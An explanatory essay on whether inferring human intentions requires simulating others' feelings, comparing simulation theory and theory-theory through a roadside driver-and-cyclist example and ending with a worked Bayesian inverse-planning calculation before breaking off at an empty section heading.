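# Does inferring human intentions require affective simulation, and what follows for AI systems

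## What it means to infer an intention by simulating a feeling

Philosophers and psychologists use the term mindreading, along with theory of mind and mentalizing, to mean attributing mental states such as beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions to other people. People do this all day, mostly without noticing, and researchers have argued since the 1980s about how they do it. Part of that argument is about whether people have to re-create someone else's feeling to work out what that person is about to do.

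A cyclist has fallen, and a driver stops hard beside the bicycle, gets out and walks over fast, either to help the cyclist or to confront them. A bystander across the road has a couple of seconds to judge which. The bystander has at least four separate things to judge.

| | The driver means to help | The driver means to confront |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Movement | Brakes, gets out, walks over fast | Brakes, gets out, walks over fast |
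| Goal | Get the cyclist out of the traffic | Make the cyclist answer for a scraped door |
| Belief behind the goal | The cyclist is hurt | The cyclist swerved into the car |
| Emotion | Alarm, concern | Anger |

The intention is the goal or plan that guides the action, so it belongs in the second row. It is distinct from the movement and from the feeling that comes with it.

The movement looks much the same in both columns. Critics have long objected that watching a movement is not enough to infer an intention, because different intentions can produce the same movement. *The visible face of intention* disputes how far this objection goes, arguing that the kinematics of a movement (the fine detail of how it unfolds) differ with the intention behind it, and that observers pick up the difference. In *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*, Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016) found that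 people who watched simple motor acts relied on a subset of these details, and that how well they told the intentions apart on each trial varied with how strongly the movement showed them. So the driver's walk may well reveal something about the driver's intention. But helping and confronting are very different from simple motor acts, since they depend on what the driver thinks has just happened.

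In *Mirror neuron brain regions contribute to identifying actions, but not intentions*, Thompson, Bird and Catmur (2022) separated what a person is doing from why they are doing it. They showed volunteers photographs of mimed hand actions and asked whether each photograph matched a phrase. For the same photograph, the phrase could describe the action, such as "to turn", or the intention, such as "to open". Judging actions and judging intentions engaged partly different brain regions.

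Emotion is the easiest of the four to confuse with intention, because anger often goes with confronting and concern with helping. But a bystander who correctly identifies someone's emotion can still misjudge their intention. A driver who is furious at a cyclist for riding without lights may call an ambulance, and an off-duty nurse may help while feeling very little.

### Two accounts of mindreading

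Simulation theory holds that people read minds mainly by using their own mental processes to re-create another person's state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates it with chess. To guess an opponent's next move, a player imagines having her beliefs and aims, decides what to do on that basis, and attributes the resulting decision to her. The player's decision-making runs "off-line", which means it produces a pretend decision instead of an actual move. The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal launched the modern version of the theory in 1986, and its supporters still disagree about what counts as a simulation. A bystander using this method imagines being at the wheel when the cyclist falls, and works out what they would intend to do as they got out of the car.

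Theory-theory is the view that people read minds by applying a largely tacit body of knowledge about how mental states cause behaviour, meaning that they use most of it without being able to state it. A typical principle would be that someone who wants an outcome and believes an action will bring it about will decide on that action, other things being equal. Theorists differ over where the knowledge comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) describes versions in which it matures from an innate mechanism, each child builds it by collecting evidence and revising hypotheses much as a scientist would, or children learn it from their culture as they learn to read. A bystander who works this way might notice that the driver checked the car door before walking over, and infer from what people with damaged cars generally want that the driver intends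 to confront the cyclist.

Neither view is specifically about emotion. A theory-theorist can treat emotion as one more piece of information ("angry people tend to confront"), and a simulation theorist can hold that people re-create only beliefs and aims. Most researchers now expect that people use both processes, but nobody has established in what proportions.

### Re-creating a decision and re-creating an emotion

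Affective simulation is the kind of simulation in which an observer re-creates another person's emotion, using the mechanism that produces the observer's own emotions, as a step towards judging the other person's state of mind. Alvin Goldman, the philosopher who did most to make simulation theory prominent, divides simulation-based mindreading into three stages, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with an example of disgust. Lisa sees John's disgusted face and disgust arises in her; she recognises the state as disgust; she judges that John is disgusted. At the roadside, the bystander would see the driver's set jaw, feel a flicker of anger, recognise it and conclude that the driver is angry. To infer that the driver also intends a confrontation, the bystander would need a further step that affective simulation alone does not supply.

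Simulating a decision does not require any of this. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, somebody imagines wanting a beer and believing that the café ahead sells it, uses both as inputs to their own decision-making, and reaches a pretend decision to go in, all without needing to feel anything.

The line between simulating a decision and simulating a feeling is less clear than the examples suggest. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* observes that people putting themselves in another's place often stop short of a full decision and only establish which options would be attractive. If finding an option attractive is partly a matter of feeling, then simulating a decision involves emotion too. The same text suggests that another person's expression, echoed in one's own face and gut, may sway a vicarious decision even when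 one fails to identify the emotion. Feeling would then help people infer intentions without their having to label the emotion first. But the possibility that this happens is little evidence about whether people could infer intentions without it.

Affective empathy and cognitive empathy overlap with these terms. Affective empathy is feeling something like what another person feels, in response to their feeling it. *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* uses a stricter, four-part definition from de Vignemont and Singer: the empathizer is in an affective state, the state resembles the other person's, it was caused by observing or imagining the other person's feeling, and the empathizer knows that this is its source. If only the last condition is missing, the state is emotional contagion, as when panic spreads through a crowd. Cognitive empathy is correctly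 identifying what another person thinks or feels, whether or not one shares it. A con artist, for example, needs a lot of cognitive empathy but can work without affective empathy.

Affective empathy need not be affective simulation, because a shared feeling need not lead to any judgement. The bystander might catch the driver's fear, know that it is the driver's, and draw no conclusion about what the driver will do next.

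Specialists are unhappy with this vocabulary. For *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) asked a panel of 45 researchers to agree on definitions. Of those who voted, 82 per cent wanted "mentalizing" to replace "mindreading", and 85 per cent wanted it to replace "cognitive empathy", because the panel's definitions of "mentalizing" and "cognitive empathy" were largely the same. Both older terms are still common, and "cognitive empathy" at least marks the contrast with shared feeling.

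### Three claims of rising strength

Someone who holds that reading intentions depends on emotion could mean any of these:

- People often use their own emotions to read others.
- A person without the relevant emotions cannot judge others' intentions accurately. Call this necessity in humans.
- No system of any kind can judge human intentions accurately without emotions. Call this necessity in general.

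Evidence that people often use their emotions to infer intentions does not show that they need to, because they may have another way to reach the same answer. Someone who usually detects a driver's anger by feeling a twinge of anger themselves might, without the twinge, infer it from the slammed door and the pointing finger. Goldman himself claims only that mindreading is often based on simulation, and he declined to say how often. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft proposed a more useful approach, which judges a faculty's importance by what happens when it is missing or damaged.

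That is the right sort of evidence for necessity in humans, but it has two problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that simulation theorists have never given a principled account of how much worse a person's mindreading must get before the impairment counts as significant. Researchers would also need to specify "the relevant emotions" before running the test, because a patient who has lost disgust but kept anger is a poor test case for the driver example.

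Even if humans must simulate feelings to infer intentions, it doesn't follow that every system must. Evolution may have left human brains with only one workable way to infer intentions from behaviour, and engineers need not use the same one. The encyclopedia distinguishes a cognitive process, a piece of information processing, from the physical mechanism that carries it out. For example, both a brain and a computer can parse a sentence. If inferring an intention is like parsing in this respect, a system with no emotional machinery could do it too. That resemblance is in dispute, so the distinction only leaves the possibility open.

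If no system of any kind can read intentions without emotions, then no person can. A single person who lacked the relevant emotions and still read intentions accurately would therefore refute both the general necessity claim and the claim about humans. A machine that did so would refute only the general claim. So the performance of language models matters a good deal for the general claim but has little bearing on the claim about humans, and it matters only if the models really have no emotions.

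### Four things emotion might affect

Suppose people with blunted emotions were worse than others at telling helpful drivers from hostile ones. Only some of the possible explanations would support the claim that humans must simulate feelings to infer intentions.

They might try to judge the driver and get it wrong. Both necessity claims are about this kind of failure, a failure of accuracy.

Some people might judge others' intentions well when asked to, but not try otherwise. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, an article on moral decisions in psychopathy, describes this pattern. (Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves shallow emotion, lack of remorse and manipulation.) People with elevated psychopathic traits perform about as well as others on tasks that explicitly require taking someone's perspective, but considerably worse on tasks that do not. *Dissociating Empathy From Perspective-Taking*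 also attributes the reduced empathy seen in narcissism and psychopathy to motivation rather than incapacity. However, *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* cites two recent meta-analyses that found significant deficits in both cognitive and affective empathy, with slightly larger deficits in affective empathy. Even so, a study that measures only what people do spontaneously may underestimate what they can do.

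A third possibility is that emotion matters for learning the skill in childhood but much less for using it afterwards. *Growing decision-making*, on school-age children, describes the usual sequence. Infants begin with emotional contagion, an automatic sharing of others' feelings. Deliberate perspective-taking develops during childhood, and by the age of four children can represent what is in another person's mind. This order does not show that the early sharing makes the later skill possible. If it does, an adult who loses an emotion through brain injury should keep most of the ability, while a child who never had the emotion should struggle to gain it. Studies of adult patients could then find little or no impairment even if those patients had needed emotion to develop the ability.

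Finally, people may read the driver correctly and not care, like a bystander who sees that the driver is about to hit the cyclist and walks on. Conversely, *Feeling, caring, knowing*, a study of boys with psychopathic tendencies or autism, cites earlier work suggesting that autistic people have trouble working out others' points of view but show as much concern as anyone else once they have the information in a form they can use. Shared feeling and concern don't always go together either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* (2008) notes that a detached recognition of someone's need may be enough for sympathy, while a person overwhelmed by another's suffering may become too distressed to attend to the sufferer.

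### Why evidence about faces bears only indirectly on intentions

Much of the best evidence for affective simulation comes from experiments on recognising emotions in faces. In a 2003 brain-imaging study by Wicker and colleagues, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, volunteers watched films of disgusted faces and later inhaled foul smells. The same area, the left anterior insula, responded preferentially to both. This result lends support to simulation theory, but it concerns recognising an emotion, and the bystander has to identify a goal.

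The driver's goal also depends on beliefs that a face doesn't show. An angry driver may believe that the cyclist swerved into the car, or that a van knocked the cyclist down and sped off. In the second case the driver is probably coming to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on empathy separates basic mindreading, such as seeing that someone is afraid or is reaching for a cup, from understanding people in terms of their reasons. Understanding people's reasons involves quite different brain areas, and whether it works by simulation or by inference from knowledge is much more controversial.

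Loose terminology obscures the difference between inferring emotions and inferring intentions. Quesque and colleagues complain that researchers use the same term for explicitly ascribing a belief and for sorting emotional faces into categories. *The Dual Facets of Emotion Perception in Adult Attachment Representations*, a recent review, defines cognitive empathy to include inferring both emotions and intentions. A patient who fails a face test may then be recorded as having poor cognitive empathy, and a reader could easily assume that this covers intentions, which nobody tested. Gillespie, Mitchell and Abu-Akel (2017), in *Autistic traits and positive psychotic experiences modulate the association of psychopathic tendencies*, treat inferring thoughts, intentions and beliefs as one ability and understanding feelings as another, and they distinguish both from feeling what someone else feels.

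Faces can still help people infer intentions. When the driver's expression is the only clue, a bystander with a deficit in reading faces will presumably guess the goal less accurately. In other scenes, the effect of the deficit depends on what other clues there are. If the driver takes a first-aid kit out of the boot, the bystander can ignore the face.

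## Philosophical arguments for simulation and for theory

A bystander who sees the driver take a first-aid kit out of the boot still has to infer the driver's intention. Simulation theorists and theory-theorists disagree about how people make that inference. Most of their arguments concern beliefs and decisions. Emotion is essential in only a few versions of simulation theory, and then only for some judgements.

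### From sympathy to simulation

Robert Gordon traces the idea of simulation to David Hume's account of sympathy in 1739 and Adam Smith's in 1759. For Hume, an observer first infers someone's passion from outward signs such as the face and voice, and the idea of that passion then grows lively enough to become the passion itself. The observer therefore identifies the feeling before sharing it. Smith's account is much closer to affective simulation, because his observer imagines being in the other person's situation and learns something from the feeling that results.

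Other simulation theorists see forerunners in Wilhelm Dilthey's approach to understanding historical agents and in Theodor Lipps's 1903 account of empathy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on simulation. Gordon and Jane Heal independently launched the modern theory in 1986, and Heal called the process replication. Alvin Goldman joined them in 1989, contrasting mindreading driven by a process with mindreading driven by stored information. In 1998 he and the neuroscientist Vittorio Gallese linked simulation to mirror neurons, cells that fire both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same, and in 2006 he published *Simulating Minds*. By then the theory had expanded to cover automatic responses to other people's faces and bodies as well as deliberate imagining, and emotion matters most in the automatic responses.

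### What counts as a simulation

On Goldman's definition, one mental state simulates another when it resembles the other in some important respect, such as its content, its effects or how it feels, and this resemblance is one of its functions. Resemblance alone isn't enough because it is symmetric. If a bystander's flicker of anger resembled a driver's rage, the driver would also count as simulating the bystander. The function requirement avoids this problem because it can hold in only one direction. For example, visual imagery plausibly has the function of resembling sight, but the reverse isn't true.

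Susan Hurley objected in 2008 that this definition is still too broad. The encyclopedia illustrates her point with a character called Rosanna, who can reason her way from detailed knowledge of vision to a mental image of a banana without using her visual system. Her image resembles the sight of a banana and has the right function, but she produced it by applying a theory. Hurley therefore defined simulation by reuse. When people visualise something, they reuse the visual system for something other than its primary function of seeing. Goldman thought reuse alone was also too broad. Someone who pictures the Golden Gate Bridge while Lisa looks at a banana is reusing the visual system, but is hardly simulating what Lisa sees.

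The encyclopedia settles on a combined definition. One state simulates another if:

- both are mental states, and the first resembles the second in significant respects;
- the second comes from the use of some mechanism;
- the first comes from the reuse of a mechanism of the same type.

On this definition, a bystander simulates the driver's anger only if the mechanism that produces the bystander's own anger is producing something like anger on the driver's behalf. It follows by definition that nobody can simulate an emotion without the mechanism for having it, but this doesn't establish what Rosanna could do without simulating. If she had never been angry but knew in enough detail what anger does to people, she might still be right about what the driver intends, even though she would not be simulating the driver.

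Heal would leave mechanisms out of the definition of simulation. She imagines a mind with two decision-making mechanisms that follow the same principles, one working on real beliefs and desires and the other on imagined ones. If decisions from the second mechanism still count as simulations, a simulation doesn't need to share a mechanism with what it simulates. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft reply that one mechanism is more economical than two, and that people's real beliefs affect their imagined decisions, which would be strange if the two mechanisms ran separately. If Heal is right, a system could in principle simulate anger by following the same principles as an angry person, even if its mechanisms were quite different.

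### From a simulated state to a judgement

Goldman's three stages (simulate, introspect, attribute) apply to beliefs as well as to the disgust that Lisa catches from John. Suppose Tom believes that Fido is a dog and that all dogs enjoy watching television. An observer imagines believing both things, lets their own reasoning run, and forms the imagined belief that Fido enjoys watching television. Next the observer introspects, which for Goldman means that a mechanism takes the neural properties of the state as input and returns its type, such as belief or disgust. Finally the observer judges that Tom has the belief. Goldman counts only this judgement as mindreading, and the two earlier stages as its causes.

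Gallese and some others hold the stronger view that Lisa's mirrored disgust already represents John's disgust, so she needs no further judgement. Critics including Goldman and Heal reply that undergoing a feeling is different from judging that someone else has it. The critics have the stronger argument, at least about accuracy, because a bystander might feel a flicker of anger on seeing the driver and attribute it to their own bad morning rather than to the driver.

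Gordon's account omits the introspection and, in most cases, the judgement. His observer imagines being Tom, much as an actor plays a part, rather than asking "what would I think in Tom's place?" and then looking inward. While the observer is playing the part, "I" refers to Tom. To find out whether Tom believes that Fido enjoys television, the observer asks, in the part, whether Fido enjoys television. Gordon calls this the ascent routine, and he bases it on Gareth Evans's observation that people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true.

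Peter Carruthers, a theory-theorist, objects to both accounts. If reading others depends on introspection, as Goldman thinks, there ought to be people who introspect perfectly well but cannot attribute mental states to others, and Carruthers argues that no such cases exist. Against Gordon, he argues that the ascent routine may work for beliefs but is hard to extend to goals, decisions and intentions. A person can find out whether they believe it is raining by looking outside, but they cannot find out what they intend to do in the same way, which leaves a gap in Gordon's account of how people read intentions.

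Gordon's ideas about how children learn to talk about their minds may help explain how simulation could work without introspection. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, children first say "I want this one" to get the thing, without meaning to describe themselves, though the words usually do describe them accurately. An observer playing the driver could likewise say "I'm going to have this out with him" without introspecting. *Simulation Theory With or Without Introspection* defends Gordon against Goldman in a similar way, drawing on Wittgenstein's view that people who ascribe mental states to themselves are expressing those states.

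Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, describes an even simpler process. When a person plans a route, their planning system takes account of a puddle in the path. Gordon proposes that when the system works backwards from someone else's action to the plan behind it, it still uses the puddle as an input, without marking it as a fact known to anyone in particular. He calls this agent-neutral coding. It resembles video compression, in which each frame starts as a copy of the previous one and only the changes need encoding.

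Suppose the bystander at the roadside has seen a van clip the cyclist, scrape the driver's car and speed off. By default, the bystander's planning system treats the van as available to everyone, and so in effect credits the driver with knowing about it. Then the driver strides up to the cyclist, pointing at the scraped door, which makes no sense if the driver knows about the van. So the bystander disconnects the van from the driver's plan, which marks the driver as ignorant of it. The bystander may also have to add a stand-in "fact", that the cyclist swerved into the car, to attribute a false belief to the driver. Gordon thinks these extra steps explain why young children and non-human primates can attribute knowledge but not belief.

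Gordon treats emotions separately, because people don't generally plan to be angry. He suggests that when someone looks frightened, observers search the scene for something frightening, using their own system for generating emotions to pick it out. In his example, an observer sees a rival for an award looking elated beside a posted list of winners. The observer would be pleased to find their own name there, but automatically considers the list from the rival's point of view. The bystander could work out what the driver is angry about in the same way, which would help in inferring the driver's intention, since a person angry at a cyclist is likely to act differently from one angry at a van. Gordon calls this account plausible but cites no experiments for it. He doesn't argue against the possibility that the bystander could pick out the scraped door just by knowing what annoys drivers.

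### What the theory in theory-theory contains

According to what theory-theorists call the law of the practical syllogism, people choose the actions they believe will get them what they want. Other laws link the mind to the senses. For example, someone whose eyes work and are directed at an object in good light will see it.

In 1956, Wilfrid Sellars imagined a community that could talk only about behaviour, until a man called Jones explained what people did by positing inner episodes modelled on speech. David Lewis later argued that words such as "belief" and "desire" get their meaning from the commonsense platitudes in which they occur, as theoretical terms get theirs from a theory. If the same is true of "anger", then understanding the word means knowing what provokes anger and what angry people tend to do, which someone could know without ever having been angry.

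Theorists who think the theory is innate usually place it in a module, a mental mechanism dedicated to one subject and largely closed off from the person's other knowledge. On their view, concepts such as belief are innate, and experience only triggers and adjusts them. On the child-as-scientist view, children have to work out even the concept of belief, and most have added the idea that beliefs can be false to their theory by about age four.

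That age comes from false-belief tasks, which test whether someone can predict what a person with a mistaken belief will do. Three-year-olds mostly fail the spoken versions and four-year-olds pass. But Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported in 2005 that 15-month-olds looked longer when an actor reached somewhere that didn't fit her false belief. If the infants really were tracking beliefs, this favours something innate. Differences between cultures favour learning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on theory-theory, 80 per cent of more than 500 preschoolers in the United States, Canada, Australia and Germany grasped that people can hold different beliefs before they grasped that someone may not know a fact. Chinese and Iranian children learned the two ideas in the opposite order.

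The two versions differ somewhat in the role they give emotion. If children build a theory from evidence, they can presumably draw on their own feelings, so a child without those feelings would have less evidence to use. A child with the relevant concepts built in would not need those feelings.

### The driver by both routes

Suppose now that the bystander sees a scrape on the car door but missed how it got there. A simulating bystander pretends to be at the wheel, to have heard the scrape, to think that the cyclist swerved, and to care about the door. Their own decision-making turns these inputs into a pretend decision to get out and confront the cyclist. The bystander then pretends to think that the cyclist is hurt and to want the cyclist safe, and the pretend decision is to help. Either decision would lead the driver to stop hard and walk over fast, so the bystander needs another clue.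 When the driver stops to inspect the door first, only the first set of inputs explains this.

A bystander with a theory applies the practical syllogism twice, once to a driver who wants an apology and once to a driver who wants to get the cyclist out of the traffic. Both predict the walk. To choose between them, the bystander uses more specific generalisations, for example that people whose cars have just been hit want someone to take responsibility, and that people hurrying to help don't stop to look at paintwork.

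The two bystanders reach the same verdict, so the verdict doesn't show which method each used. Their mistakes would be better evidence. A bystander who doesn't care about cars, and who simulates without correcting for that, will tend to expect help. Simulation theorists treat such egocentric errors as evidence for their view. A bystander who relies on a theory will make mistakes when one of its generalisations is wrong, such as a generalisation about people who check their paintwork.

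Neither bystander has had to feel anything so far, but pretending to mind about the door could cause some real irritation and push the simulated decision towards arguing.

### Why store a theory if one can reuse oneself?

The economy argument was one of the first motives for simulation theory, and Gordon still relies heavily on it. It holds that a brain that already makes decisions has no obvious need for a separate theory of decision-making. The encyclopedia's earlier entry uses the example of a lost credit card. Predicting by theory what someone will do about it requires a principle, roughly that people will probably act if they believe something bad will happen otherwise, don't want it to happen, and don't expect acting to cause anything worse. It would be strange to use that principle to predict one's own behavior. Most people would just imagine the card gone and see what they would do,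 and they can do the same for somebody else.

Simulation also places demands on the mind, however. Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, list the extra components it needs: something that generates pretend beliefs and desires, reasoning and decision-making systems that can run on them, and a way to take the resulting decision off-line and use it as a prediction. The simulator must also make an effort to keep their own preferences from influencing the prediction. How these demands compare with those of storing a theory is an empirical question, and nobody in the debate has quantified the difference.

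Stich and Nichols also complain that "simulation" covers processes with little in common. For example, a person can predict how a distorted room will look to somebody through a peephole by looking through the peephole, or how a drug will make somebody feel by taking the drug. They call this actual-situation simulation, and nobody doubts that it happens. But it involves no pretence, so it doesn't show that people also run their minds on pretend inputs, which is the controversial claim.

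The distinction between using a mechanism and reusing it matters in the roadside case because the bystander has just watched a cyclist fall in traffic and may well be alarmed. If the bystander then assumes that the driver is alarmed too, they are using their own real emotion, produced in the ordinary way, as a guide to the driver's. This isn't simulation under the combined definition, since the bystander is using the alarm mechanism, not reusing it. Even so, someone incapable of alarm couldn't read people this way.

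Economy is a poor argument for either necessity claim. Reusing a mechanism saves effort only for someone who already has it. A person who has never been angry has no anger to reuse, so a theory of anger would be the more economical option for that person, and possibly the only one.

### Does simulation collapse into theory?

Daniel Dennett argued in 1987 that simulation is a kind of theorizing. If someone pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what they will do when the wind blows, what comes to mind depends on what they know about physics. Dennett saw no reason why pretending to have another person's beliefs should be any different.

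Heal and Goldman both answered that a person needs a theory to simulate a bridge, which is unlike them, but not to simulate another person, whose mind works much like their own. The simulator can start from the other person's beliefs and desires, reason as they normally would, and reach roughly the same result without knowing how minds work. Frank Jackson objected in 1999 that the simulator must then be assuming that people are psychologically similar, and that this assumption is itself a piece of theory. The usual reply is that the similarity only has to exist, and the simulator doesn't need to know about it.

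This answers Jackson's point for simple cases but is less convincing where people differ. A bystander who knows that the driver is drunk, or much more hot-tempered than most people, has to adjust the simulation, and it's hard to see how they would know what to adjust without some general knowledge of drink or temper. Simulation theorists reply that one can take on another person's habits as an actor takes on a role. That may be so, but actors research their roles, so they also rely on knowledge about the people they play.

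In their answer to Dennett, Heal and Goldman accept that when two systems are very different, one can predict the other only by theory. They don't suggest that such prediction must fail, and engineers predict the behaviour of bridges rather well. Their answer therefore doesn't support the general necessity claim, since it gives no reason to think that a system unlike a human being would be unable to predict human beings. This leaves open whether a good enough theory of people exists.

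Heal herself worried about a subtler version of the collapse. *Simulation vs. Theory Theory* (Heal 1994) starts from Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge. Someone tacitly knows a theory if, for each of its propositions, a separate element inside them mediates between their explicit premises and conclusions, and if the causal pattern among these elements matches the logic of the theory. Heal then imagines that she could unhook her heart, feed it pretend inputs and read off the result. Asked about a man who has climbed three flights of stairs, she would answer that his heart rate will rise to 120. Each feature of her heart, such as its size or the resilience of its muscle, contributes to her answers just as an axiom about hearts would. By Davies's account, she has a tacit theory of hearts simply because she has a heart she can consult. A mind run off-line would be a tacit theory of minds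 for the same reason, and the dispute between simulation and theory would disappear.

Stich and Nichols had proposed that the dispute could continue over whether the information is stored outside the person's own system for practical reasoning. Heal notes that, oddly, on this criterion someone who carried a spare mind around for experiments would have a theory, while someone who ran the same experiments on their only mind would not. She doubts that anything central to the philosophy of mind depends on that difference. But where the information is stored does matter for emotion. If people use their own capacity for anger to predict anger, losing that capacity should damage their predictions, whatever the method is called, whereas predictions based on separately stored information should survive.

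### Heal's restriction, and what it leaves for emotion

In *Co-Cognition and Off-Line Simulation*, Heal (2009) changes the question by distinguishing an empirical hypothesis about hidden workings from an a priori claim about how a person's abilities relate to each other. Her a priori claim is that people think about a thought by thinking about its subject matter. To work out what a driver who believes the cyclist is bleeding will conclude next, a bystander has to think about bleeding and ambulances, and no separate body of knowledge about minds could replace that thinking.

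This works only where one thought gives a reason for the next, so Heal restricts simulation to rational transitions between states with content, meaning states that are about something. If someone wants sushi and believes they can get it by calling Yama Sushi, an observer can follow the reasoning and predict the call. A drug's effects don't follow from such reasoning, so an observer needs information about the drug to predict them. Stich and Nichols call Heal's restriction unprincipled, and *Rethinking Co-cognition*, a later reply to Heal, calls her thesis vague and contentious.

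Anger falls partly on each side of Heal's line. The driver is angry *that the cyclist swerved into the car*, so the anger has content, and it follows intelligibly from the belief. In a passage that Stich and Nichols quote, Heal includes feelings among the things an observer can develop from given thoughts, but adds that in the observer the outcome is only imagined or hypothetical. A bystander could therefore stay calm while working out that the driver has grounds for anger and a reason to confront the cyclist. The rest of anger, such as the pounding heart and the shortened patience, seems more like the drug's effects, and the bystander would need a theory for that part.

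So Heal's account seems to give real feeling no essential role. A sympathiser could resist this conclusion by extending her argument. If thinking about someone's thoughts requires the ability to think about what those thoughts are about, then thinking about what infuriates someone might require the ability to find things infuriating, much as it may take a sense of humour to tell which jokes people will find funny. This seems to me the best philosophical case for giving emotion an essential role. But a bystander who has merely learned which things infuriate people will get the common cases right, so the argument would have to rest on unfamiliar cases, where the bystander has not learned what to expect.

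### Which versions of simulation need a feeling

Goldman divides simulation into two levels. Imagination controls high-level simulation, which is typically conscious and voluntary. Examples include picturing a scene, imagining a movement, and pretending to believe, want or decide something. Low-level simulation is typically automatic and unconscious, and starts in response to something the observer perceives. The standard example is mirroring a disgusted face.

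The case for reuse is stronger for visual imagery than for imagined beliefs. Patients with left neglect, who don't perceive the left half of the visual scene, also leave out the left half of scenes they imagine, which suggests that people use the same system to visualise and to see. Direct evidence is scarce for imagined beliefs, according to the encyclopedia. Simulation theorists argue instead that imagined beliefs behave like real ones and that evolution tends to reuse existing mechanisms. Yet inferring an intention depends on imagined beliefs, along with imagined desires and decisions.

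| Account | How the bystander reads the driver | Must the bystander be capable of anger? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goldman, low-level | Catches anger from the driver's face, recognises it and attributes it | Yes, but this identifies an emotion and not yet a goal |
| Goldman, high-level | Pretends to have the driver's beliefs and desires and lets a decision form | Only if the decision depends on feeling |
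| Gordon | Works back from the action using shared facts, and finds what the anger is about by using their own emotions | For explaining the anger, but not for every goal |
| Heal | Follows the driver's reasons through to an action | Apparently not |
| Theory-theory | Applies stored principles about anger and action | No, except perhaps while learning them |

Even a "yes" in the last column does not mean that humans need feeling for mindreading, since a bystander who cannot catch anger from a face can still try the methods in the other rows. Gallese's view does make feeling necessary, because it treats the mirrored feeling itself as the mindreading, but only for mindreading in that sense. A bystander without the mirrored feeling could still judge correctly that the driver was angry.

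In 2005, Gordon also made an argument that seems broader. He argued that to see something as having a mind is to see it as another "I", whose place one could take in imagination. If so, a creature that could not simulate could not represent anyone as having mental states. One reply, given in the encyclopedia, is that such a creature might still predict and explain behaviour with a theory of internal states, without thinking of them as the states of a subject. Gordon also gives no reason why the ability to take someone's place in imagination must include feeling what they feel.

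Interaction theorists, of whom Shaun Gallagher is the best known, think both camps start from a mistaken assumption. They argue that in everyday life people usually respond directly to each other's expressions and projects, and can ask why someone did something, rather than working out hidden causes as spectators. This is a fair criticism of much of the literature. A bystander close enough to call out "Is everything all right?" may soon learn what the driver wants, but one across the road still has to infer it.

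### Why most authors now combine the two

Some mindreading needs no simulation. Anyone who knows that Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar, and that he has just found one, can infer that he is happy. But the rule has exceptions, and people spot them without having learned a list. One explanation is that they imagine being in Jimmy's place and notice when a dollar wouldn't make them happy. If so, they use simulation to decide when the rule applies. Most authors have come to accept both theory and simulation, because it is hard to predict such open-ended exceptions by theory alone, and hard to predict the effects of drugs and alcohol, or the reactions of people unlike oneself, by simulation alone.

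Hybrid accounts differ in how much weight they give theory and simulation. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, like George Botterill and Peter Carruthers, treat a tacit theory as central and simulation as a supplement. Currie and Ravenscroft, Goldman and Heal treat simulation as central and give theory a smaller role. According to the encyclopedia's earlier entry, some apparent hybrids are really one theory or the other. Gordon, for example, can grant that people have theories about minds and still insist that nobody can understand those theories without being able to simulate.

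The two sides have also moved closer on how people usually explain actions. Rebecca Saxe, a leading neuroscientist on the theory side, wrote to Gordon in 2020 agreeing that people explain most everyday actions by facts and by what is valuable, and mention beliefs and desires only as exceptions or corrections. They still disagree about the mechanism. Gordon thinks people get this shared world of facts and values automatically by reusing their own planning, whereas a theory-theorist has to add it to the theory as an assumption.

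Arguments have not settled that disagreement, and neither has one promising test. In 1992 Stich and Nichols reasoned that if people predict others by simulation, their predictions shouldn't depend on what they know about psychology, since they use their own minds to generate the predictions. They pointed to experiments in which people predicted others wrongly, apparently because they lacked some psychological information. By 1997 they had conceded to Heal that this was not decisive, because what a person knows can also affect the mechanisms that simulation theorists propose.

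Philosophical arguments can still help identify what evidence to look for. If some people lose an emotion and also lose the ability to recognise it in others, they were probably not relying on stored knowledge to recognise it. Such paired deficits are among Goldman's main evidence for simulation. Losing an emotion could also make it harder to tell a driver who means to help from one who means to confront. How much harder would depend on how well other methods work, which none of these arguments quantifies.

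## Computer models that infer goals without having feelings

One of those other methods can be written out as arithmetic. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people understand actions by running planning in reverse. They start with what somebody did and work out which goal would have made it a sensible choice, much as Gordon's bystander works back from the driver's action. A computer can do this without feeling anything, so these models give some idea of how well a mindreader can infer goals without emotions.

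### From a first-aid kit to a goal

The prior is how likely the bystander thinks each goal is before the driver does anything. Suppose the bystander thinks helping and confronting are equally likely, so each has a prior of 0.5.

The bystander also needs to know how much each action is worth to a driver with each goal. The values below are invented, but their ordering is reasonable. For example, a first-aid kit is more useful for helping than for arguing.

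| The driver's goal | Value of fetching the kit | Value of walking straight over | Chance of fetching the kit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help | 9 | 7 | 0.88 |
| Confront | 7 | 9 | 0.12 |

The last column is calculated by assuming that people choose better actions more often, but not always. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the action's value and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The driver chooses at random when β = 0 and almost always takes the best action when β is high. With β = 1, a driver who wants to help fetches the kit with probability e⁹ / (e⁹ + e⁷), or about 0.88.

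Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal given the action. This is proportional to the probability of the action given the goal, multiplied by the goal's prior probability. If the driver fetches the kit, the product is 0.5 × 0.88 for helping and 0.5 × 0.12 for confronting. Dividing each product by their sum gives a probability of about 0.88 that the driver means to help.

The answer depends heavily on the bystander's assumptions. A bystander who thinks only one driver in ten would help reaches a probability of 0.45 after seeing the same kit. One who starts at even odds but thinks people choose rather erratically (β = 0.5) reaches 0.73.

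### How closely the models match people

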